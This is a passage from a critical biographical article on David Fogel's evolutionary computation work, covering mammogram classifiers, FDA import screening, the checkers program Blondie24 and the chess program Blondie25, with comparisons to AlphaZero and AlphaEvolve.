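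For suspicious masses, the best networks had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.92, meaning that a network would score a randomly chosen malignant mass higher than a randomly chosen benign one about 92 percent of the time. With the threshold set to catch 95 percent of cancers, the networks correctly identified about 63 percent of benign masses, which would have spared those patients unnecessary biopsies. When the researchers included microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits, the area fell to 0.85.

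Networks with two hidden nodes did as well as networks with more, and better than networks with one. With 13 inputs and one output, a network with two hidden nodes has 31 adjustable numbers, counting one bias per node. Earlier networks with similar accuracy were about ten times as complex, and 300 weights is more than the number of patients in this study. A small network is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data, and a doctor has a better chance of understanding it.

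The company also used small evolved networks in chemistry. Landavazo and colleagues evolved one to predict how strongly a family of molecules would bind to a bacterial enzyme, and it did about as well as an earlier model while using only 3 of the 27 available features. They argued that backpropagation, the standard training method, encourages oversized networks. Because it always adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces error, it can get stuck in a local optimum, and the designer then adds nodes to get it out. This argument now looks weak for large networks, almost all of which are trained by gradient methods, but evolution is workable for a network with 31 weights.

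It is less clear that the mammogram problem needed a neural network. A companion paper, *Using evolutionary computation to learn about detecting breast cancer* (Fogel, Angeline and colleagues, 1998), reports that linear models of the same 216 cases also made suitable classifiers. By the test David later described to Flyover Labs, ordinary statistics might have been enough.

U.S. News & World Report's *Touched by nature* (1998) said the government had hired the company to build computers that would read mammograms faster and more cheaply than a radiologist. In the published system, however, Wasson read the mammograms and the network evaluated his numbers. All the patients had already been sent for biopsy, and about half had cancer, so the results don't show how the system would perform in routine screening, where cancer is rare. By the end of 2001 the project had run out of funding, and David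 was looking for a new partner.

### Military planning

Evolutionary computation needs a way to score solutions, but Lawrence's military clients often couldn't tell him what they wanted. Around 1991 he asked F-16 pilots at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada what their best fallback would be if a mission failed. They said they talked about winning, not losing. On the drive home he worked out what he called the Valuated State Space Approach, in which a client must list the possible outcomes, from the best to the catastrophic, and say how much each is worth.

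A made-up example shows why the fallback positions matter. Suppose destroying a target without losses is worth 100, missing it without losses is worth 40, and missing it and losing an aircraft is worth −100. Plan A has a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst, for an expected value of 40. Plan B has a 50 percent chance each of the best and middle outcomes, for an expected value of 70. A commander who thinks only about winning will choose plan A despite its lower expected value.

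At the end of 2001 the company had a contract to plan cruise missile strikes, a job that Lawrence said took people 12 or 13 hours. A plan had to assign missiles and launch times to targets and avoid risks such as firing over another ship or letting a missile fall short onto a mosque. It was better to use missiles from a ship about to go home than from one that had just arrived. Each of these preferences could raise or lower a plan's score.

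Some officers asked how a program could replace their 20 years of experience. Lawrence replied that they could put their own plans into the first generation, and the good ones would survive. A two-star admiral turned the approach down because he didn't want anyone to be able to measure how well he was doing his job.

ETHW also lists weapons launch planning among David's applications. Lawrence described the contracts and methods but gave no figures on whether the evolved plans were better than the officers' own.

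### Import screening for the FDA

Lawrence was also bidding in 2001 to screen shipping containers by looking for inconsistencies in their paperwork, such as a declared weight that didn't match the real one. The company later worked on imports for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in a project that David led from 2003 to 2008, according to biographical accounts. Natural Selection, Inc. says the project involved developing PREDICT, the agency's system for deciding which imports to examine, and led to an FDA Honor Award in 2010.

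According to *Imported Food Safety* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, PREDICT applies if-then rules to data from the FDA, other agencies, states and foreign governments to produce a risk score for each import. The FDA then converts the score to a percentile. If the percentile is above a threshold, which depends on the type of product, PREDICT recommends holding the product for review. An officer makes the final decision.

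The agency tried PREDICT in Los Angeles in 2009 and hoped to have it running nationwide by the end of spring 2010, FDAnews reported in *FDA Expands PREDICT System to Rank Risky Imports* (2010). The rollout at all ports of entry came in 2012, according to *PREDICT*, a slide presentation by the FDA official Gregory Parcover. The system is still in use, and FDA's *Entry Screening Systems and Tools* describes it as screening every regulated shipment offered for import.

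Natural Selection's role in PREDICT is less clear. Parcover lists automated data mining and pattern discovery among PREDICT's methods, which is the sort of work the company describes. If that was its contribution, evolutionary computation probably helped find patterns in past shipments, while the rules did the daily screening. The company itself is the source for both its role and the award.

In 2011 the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society gave Natural Selection its first Outstanding Organization Award. David had been the society's president two years earlier.

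### Trading, EffectCheck and tinnitus

David's other ventures are known mainly from what he has said about them. In 2006 he started Natural Selection Financial to trade on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Its programs looked for patterns that suggested whether the market would rise or fall the next day, and made no prediction when the direction was unclear. Because such patterns come and go, the programs kept evolving, and David said he never overruled them.

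A hedge fund group bought the technology in 2008 and put David in charge of about $60 million. He began trading institutional money that August, a month before Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the fund closed after two years. He blamed the financial crisis, which left few investors willing to put in money, and said that his results didn't generally depend on whether the market rose or fell. His explanation may well be right, but he gave no returns, so the closure is weak evidence for or against the algorithms. He then ran Natural Selection Financial as an investment advisory firm and was still working on it in 2016.

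Another of his companies, Effect Technologies, produced EffectCheck, which estimates which emotions a text is likely to arouse. David suggested using it on press releases, marketing and legal documents. He and Yanon Volcani hold a patent on the method, which means the patent office considered it new but doesn't show that its predictions are accurate.

Fogel's tinnitus project began after a virus in his right ear, around 2004, left him with severe ringing that later spread to both ears. Ordinary white noise only covered up the ringing, so he spent about two months altering the sound by hand and listening to the results. One version stopped the ringing after 30 seconds. The ringing came back gradually, but with repeated listening it went away almost completely.

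He realized he had been running an evolutionary algorithm in which his own hearing was the fitness function. With a grant from the National Science Foundation, the company automated the process so that patients could evolve their own sound, and tried it on 16 people. The number who improved is unclear from the transcript of his Flyover Labs interview, which is garbled at that point. Even a good result would be hard to interpret without a comparison group, because tinnitus can fade by itself and patients know when they are being treated. David said he had received a patent in 2009. In 2016 he was still looking for money for a second phase, and the device didn't have FDA approval.

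### The company and Fogel today

Gary Fogel is still chief executive of Natural Selection, which has moved from La Jolla to another part of San Diego. The papers listed on the company's *Additional Information* page suggest that its research has followed his interests. Most since 2012 are about biology, especially how HIV changes in different tissues. In one from 2015, Gary and colleagues used evolved neural networks to identify strains of HIV that can enter cells through either of two receptors. The last paper listed with David's name on it is from 2004. The newest is from 2019, so it is difficult to tell how much contract work the company does now.

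David's biographies still list him in founding positions there and at a company called Color Butler. They also describe him as chief scientist of Trials.ai, a San Diego company whose software helps researchers design clinical trials. The consulting firm ZS bought Trials.ai in 2023, so that title may be out of date.

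## The checkers and chess programs, 1997–2006

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Fogel, who was then in Hawaii working on the mammogram project, thought Deep Blue's success had little to do with intelligence. The computer could examine 200 million positions a second, but people had supplied its opening moves, endgame tables and rules for judging positions.

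Fogel defines intelligence as a decision-making system's ability to adapt its behavior to meet its goals in a range of environments. A dog or an ant colony can meet this definition, but Deep Blue can't because it never learns and can only play chess. In his book *Blondie24: Playing at the Edge of AI* (2002), which the San Diego Reader quotes, he called Deep Blue "an illusion of intelligence."

Fogel's own checkers program doesn't meet the definition either, because a network doesn't adapt once it has stopped evolving, and it can't play chess. The evolutionary process that produced the network might qualify, and the Fogels did argue that evolution is itself intelligent. But then it would be fair to compare that process with the team that built Deep Blue, and the team could certainly adapt.

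Fogel wanted a program to learn chess from little more than the pieces and their moves. He called Kumar Chellapilla, a graduate student at UC San Diego, who liked the idea. They had no funding and one personal computer, so they started with checkers.

### How the networks evolved

Chellapilla and Fogel published the main experiment in 2001 as *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*. Evolution produced only the neural network that scored positions. An ordinary search program used those scores to choose moves.

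Checkers uses 32 of the board's 64 squares, so the network received 32 numbers: 0 for an empty square, 1 for one of its own checkers, −1 for an opposing checker, and K or −K for a king. The value of K started at 2 and could evolve between 1 and 3.

The first layer had 91 nodes, one for every square block of the board, from the 36 three-by-three blocks up to the whole board. Each node received only the squares inside its block. The signals then passed through layers of 40 and 10 nodes to a single output between −1 (bad) and 1 (good). The output node also directly received the sum of the 32 inputs, which is the piece differential, the value of a player's pieces minus the value of the opponent's. The network had 5,046 adjustable weights and biases.

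To choose a move, the program searched four ply ahead, where a ply is one move by one player. It searched two ply deeper when a player had to jump. The network scored the position at the end of each sequence of moves, and the program worked backward from these scores, assuming that the opponent would choose the reply that was worst for the program. Suppose one move leads to a position worth 0.9 or −0.5, depending on the reply, and another leads to 0.2 or 0.1. The program would play the second move, which guarantees at least 0.1.

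Evolution then went as follows:

1. Start with 15 networks whose weights are random numbers between −0.2 and 0.2. Give every weight its own mutation step size, initially 0.05.
2. Make one offspring from each parent by self-adaptive mutation, which changes the step sizes, typically by about 8 percent, and then uses them to change the weights. K changes by −0.1, 0 or 0.1.
3. Have each of the 30 networks play five games as red against opponents drawn at random from the population. Both players get 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −2 for a loss.
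4. Keep the 15 networks with the most points.

Each generation took 150 games, so the 840 generations took 126,000 games, played over six months. Fogel told Flyover Labs that the biggest miracle of the project was that Windows NT didn't crash.

Selection used only the point totals, which reveal little about any single game. A total of −1 after five games could mean three wins and two losses, or a win, a loss and three draws. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had doubted that the result of a game alone contained enough information for a program to learn from in a practical amount of time. Most researchers therefore looked for ways to divide the credit or blame among individual moves. Chellapilla and Fogel set out to show that this wasn't necessary.

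### Playing people online

Over two months, they tested the best network from the last generation against people on the gaming site zone.com, entering its moves by hand. The program usually searched eight ply ahead. They didn't tell their opponents it was a program, and only two ever said they suspected it.

Fogel first played as David1101 and later as Obi_WanTheJedi. The strongest opponents were gracious, but some weaker ones swore at him or stalled when they were losing. He and Chellapilla guessed that these were young men and invented Blondie24, a 24-year-old mathematics student who had become good at checkers while recovering from a skiing accident. The same people now invited her to play and asked her for dates. Fogel tells this as a funny story, but his opponents hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment.

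The site rated players with the formula used in American chess:

R_new = R_old + C · (S − W), where W = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opp − R_old)/400))

S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. W is the expected score, and C is 32 for players rated below 2100. If a player rated 2046 beats one rated 2173, W is about 0.325, so the winner gains about 22 points.

Because a rating calculated this way depends on the order of the games, Chellapilla and Fogel shuffled the 165 games 5,000 times and averaged the final ratings. The mean, 2045.85, is in the expert class and was better than 99.61 percent of the site's rated players. Their standard error of 0.48 covers only the shuffling and omits the much larger uncertainty from having played just 165 games.

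The results by opponent are more informative:

| Opponent's rating | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1900 | 64 | 14 | 5 |
| 1900–1999 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| 2000–2099 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| 2100–2199 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 2200 and above | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The network's best win was against a player rated 2173, who ranked 98th among more than 80,000 players. It lost every game against masters, who are rated 2200 or higher.

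The network had finished evolving before the 165 games and did not change during them, so the Reader's profile is wrong to imply that the program needed these opponents to improve and "learned by losing."

Fogel presented the work at a conference in San Diego in July 2000, where the program won 25 games against casual players and drew one, according to Glanz (2000). Michael Conrad, whom Fogel soon succeeded as editor of *BioSystems*, told Glanz he was still surprised by how good the program was. It was much weaker than Chinook, the program Jonathan Schaeffer's group had built at the University of Alberta, which no human could match. But Chinook relied on features and weights chosen by people, a library of grandmaster games, and a table of perfect play for every position with up to eight pieces.

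### How much human expertise it used

The title's claim of using no human expertise is too strong. Chellapilla and Fogel supplied the search method, including the rule of looking further ahead when a jump is forced. They also supplied the 91 blocks, which gave the network information about which squares are near one another, and the piece differential, which is probably the most useful thing to know about a checkers position. The abstract is more accurate and lists the piece differential as something the program received.

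They also compare their networks to a person who doesn't know the object of the game, or even whether having more pieces is good or bad. The networks had an easier task, because the search program scored a won position as exactly 1 and a lost one as exactly −1, and so steered toward any win it could see. The networks were probably also built to treat having more pieces as good. The connections and biases add up to exactly 5,046 without a weight for the direct link from the piece differential to the output, which suggests that the link had a fixed strength. *Reimplementing Blondie24* (Skycak, 2022) describes for students an earlier version, from 1999, in which this link had a weight that could evolve. Chellapilla and Fogel mention that the best networks in the first generation already relied on the piece differential, with small random weights added to it.

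Still, they supplied much less than earlier researchers had. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the best-known learning program for checkers in the 1950s. He explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that he gave the program a list of features that people thought mattered, and it had to learn whether each was good or bad and how much it was worth. In 8 to 10 hours, it learned to play better than he did. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut, but it lost the rematch and was never close to the level of the best players.

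### Two matches against a piece counter

A program that searches eight moves deep and only counts pieces will beat many people. Chellapilla and Fogel tested what the network added by playing it against such a program, which valued a king at 1.5 checkers. Each match had 14 games, and both programs opened once with each of the seven possible first moves.

In the first match, both programs searched eight ply. In the second, both had two minutes of search time on the same computer. Counting pieces is much faster than running a network with 5,046 weights, so the piece counter usually searched at least two ply deeper, and sometimes six.

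| | Equal depth | Equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Network's wins, losses and draws | 10, 1, 3 | 8, 2, 4 |
| Estimated advantage, ignoring draws | 400 points | about 240 points |
| Estimated advantage, draws as half a win | about 265 points | about 160 points |
| P-value | 0.012 | 0.109 |

The estimates come from solving the rating formula for the gap between two players:

gap = 400 · log₁₀(W / (1 − W))

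With 10 wins in 11 decided games, W/(1 − W) is 10 and the rating gap is 400. With 8 wins in 10, the ratio is 4 and the gap is about 240. Chellapilla and Fogel published these two figures, but the rating system counts a draw as half a win, and including the draws makes both gaps considerably smaller.

The P-value is the chance of a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, if each decided game were a coin flip. For 10 wins in 11 this is 24/2048, or about 1.2 percent, which is good evidence that the network had learned something about checkers beyond the piece count. For 8 in 10 it is 112/1024, or about 10.9 percent, which does not meet the usual 5 percent standard. Chellapilla and Fogel nevertheless wrote that the network had beaten the piece counter "decisively" and that its extra computation was worthwhile. The second match gives some support to that conclusion, but 14 games were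 too few to establish it.

The network also finished only two games in each match by itself. In the other twelve, the two programs eventually moved pieces back and forth indefinitely, so a stronger program, Blitz98, played the games out. The results therefore show that the network usually reached better positions, but not that it could win from them. The repeated moves suggest that its endgame was weak.

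### Other evidence on self-play

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair had already found, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, that an even simpler method could learn backgammon. They started with a single champion network of 3,980 weights, all set to zero, and added random noise to make a challenger. They played the two against each other, using the same dice rolls twice with the sides reversed. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, they moved the champion's weights 5 percent of the way toward the challenger's. They later raised the standard to five out of six and then seven out of eight. The best networks won about 45 percent of their games against PUBEVAL, a strong program trained on human experts' preferences.

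Pollack and Blair doubted that self-play would work as well in other games. Dice force a backgammon program into positions it would not have chosen, and the outcome stays uncertain until late in the game. In a game without chance, two copies of a program can settle into playing the same drawn game over and over. Checkers has no dice and many draws, so Blondie24 was a harder test of self-play. Its population of 30 networks and the heavy penalty for losses may have helped. Chellapilla and Fogel noticed no sign of networks cycling among strategies that beat one another, as in rock-paper-scissors, and saw steady improvement in three other runs as well.

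Belal Al-Khateeb and Graham Kendall later rebuilt Blondie24 at the University of Nottingham. They got better players by having every network play every other instead of drawing opponents at random, which suggests that luck in the pairings had slowed evolution. Removing the piece differential, a feature supplied by humans, produced worse players, which suggests that the feature was important.

### Blondie25

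Fogel then got money from the National Science Foundation to work on chess. In *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004) began with an existing engine instead of trying again to start from almost nothing. The engine came from Digenetics, a La Jolla company that also sold the game *Evolutionary Checkers Starring Blondie24*. It included databases of openings and endgames, the usual values for the pieces (3 for a knight, 5 for a rook and so on), and tables of how much value each piece gains or loses on each square. The tables followed those in open-source chess programs.

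Evolution adjusted the piece values and tables, along with three small neural networks that scored the front two rows, the back two rows and the center of the board. Ten parents and ten offspring played one another for 50 generations, which took 36 hours. In all ten runs, the final program beat the one it had started from. The researchers named the best one Blondie25.

They then played the starting program and Blondie25 against Chessmaster 8000, a commercial program, for 120 games each. The estimated ratings were 2066 and 2437, a gain of 371 points. Fogel and colleagues warn that Chessmaster's stated ratings were too high, so 2437 isn't a reliable measure of strength. The gain is more reliable because both programs faced the same opponent, but it combines the effects of evolution with those of adding the three networks, and it comes from the best of ten runs. A year earlier, *New results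 on evolving strategies in chess* (Fogel and Hays, 2003) reported a gain of over 284 points from improving a strategy based on piece and position values, so much of the later gain may have come from tuning values that people had supplied.

At Kasparov's suggestion, the group also tested Blondie25 against Pocket Fritz 2.0, which played at the level of a strong master. Blondie25 won nine games, lost two and drew one. But Pocket Fritz ran on a 206-megahertz handheld computer, while Blondie25 ran on a much faster desktop. After 7,462 generations of evolution, Blondie25 won thirteen games against Pocket Fritz and drew three, as Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2005) reported in *Further Evolution of a Self-Learning Chess Program*.

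The last paper in the series, published in 2006 as *The Blondie25 Chess Program Competes Against Fritz 8.0 and a Human Chess Master*, tested Blondie25 against the full desktop version of Fritz. Fogel has said that Blondie25 won some games against Fritz, which he counted among the world's top five programs, and that it was the first machine learning program to beat a nationally ranked master at chess. The master was probably James Quon, rated 2301. Quon was also a staff scientist at Natural Selection and a coauthor of the chess papers, and the Chessprogramming wiki describes him as the project's chess adviser. A win against a player of that strength is still meaningful, but an opponent from outside the project would have been better.

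Later work on evolving chess programs also used human knowledge. In *Genetic Algorithms for Evolving Computer Chess Programs* (2017), Eli David, van den Herik and colleagues started with random parameters, evolved their program to imitate grandmasters' games, and then improved it by coevolution.

### AlphaZero and evolution with language models

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. That November, Fogel told Flyover Labs that the win was significant and had come sooner than he and most of his colleagues expected. But he said that AlphaGo still relied on human knowledge and that learning without it had "a long way to go."

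AlphaGo first learned from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without them. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi using only the rules and self-play. At chess it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs.

AlphaZero supports much of what Fogel had argued. It had no expert features, not even a piece count, and its only reward was the final result. Unlike Blondie24, it labeled every position in a finished game with the outcome and adjusted its weights by gradient descent to predict that outcome better. It also learned to predict which moves its own search would select, so each game provided dozens of training examples. Blondie24 used the 150 games in each generation only to decide which 15 of 30 networks to keep. That decision carries at most about 27 bits of information, so the entire run supplied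 fewer than five bits per weight.

So Newell was wrong to doubt that the final result is enough, but Fogel's way of using it was inefficient. Labeling every position with the game's outcome assigns credit crudely, since a winner's bad moves get the same label as its good ones, but it works very well over many games. The comparison isn't controlled, because AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess on thousands of specialized chips. Even so, its success is further evidence against Fogel's old worry, repeated in 2016, that gradient methods get stuck in local optima.

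Evolutionary search is also used with language models. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model generates changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores the results, and the better programs become parents. This is Lawrence Fogel's loop of variation and selection with much better-informed mutations. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969.

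Others have built similar systems. The Humies are annual prizes for evolutionary computation that competes with human work. Their *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present* lists a 2025 silver award for LLaMEA, which uses a language model to evolve new optimization algorithms. Thomas Bäck, who edited the *Handbook of Evolutionary Computation* with Fogel, is one of LLaMEA's creators. ShinkaEvolve, which aims to evolve programs with fewer trials, was a finalist in 2026.

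These systems depend on what their language models have learned from human writing, the kind of help Fogel tried to keep out of Blondie24. They fit better with his 2016 advice to engineers to start from everything already known about a problem. He thought learning from scratch was for problems that nobody knows how to solve or has even formulated.

He also thought researchers were paying too little attention to how a machine interacts with its surroundings. The rules of checkers describe the game completely, so a program can learn everything it needs from simulated games, but a simulated street may differ from a real one. Fogel said that before trusting driverless cars, he wanted to see how one moving at 30 miles an hour through a green light would handle a woman stepping out with a baby carriage, "in actuality, not in simulation." In that interview, he didn't discuss wider dangers of AI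 or how to control it.
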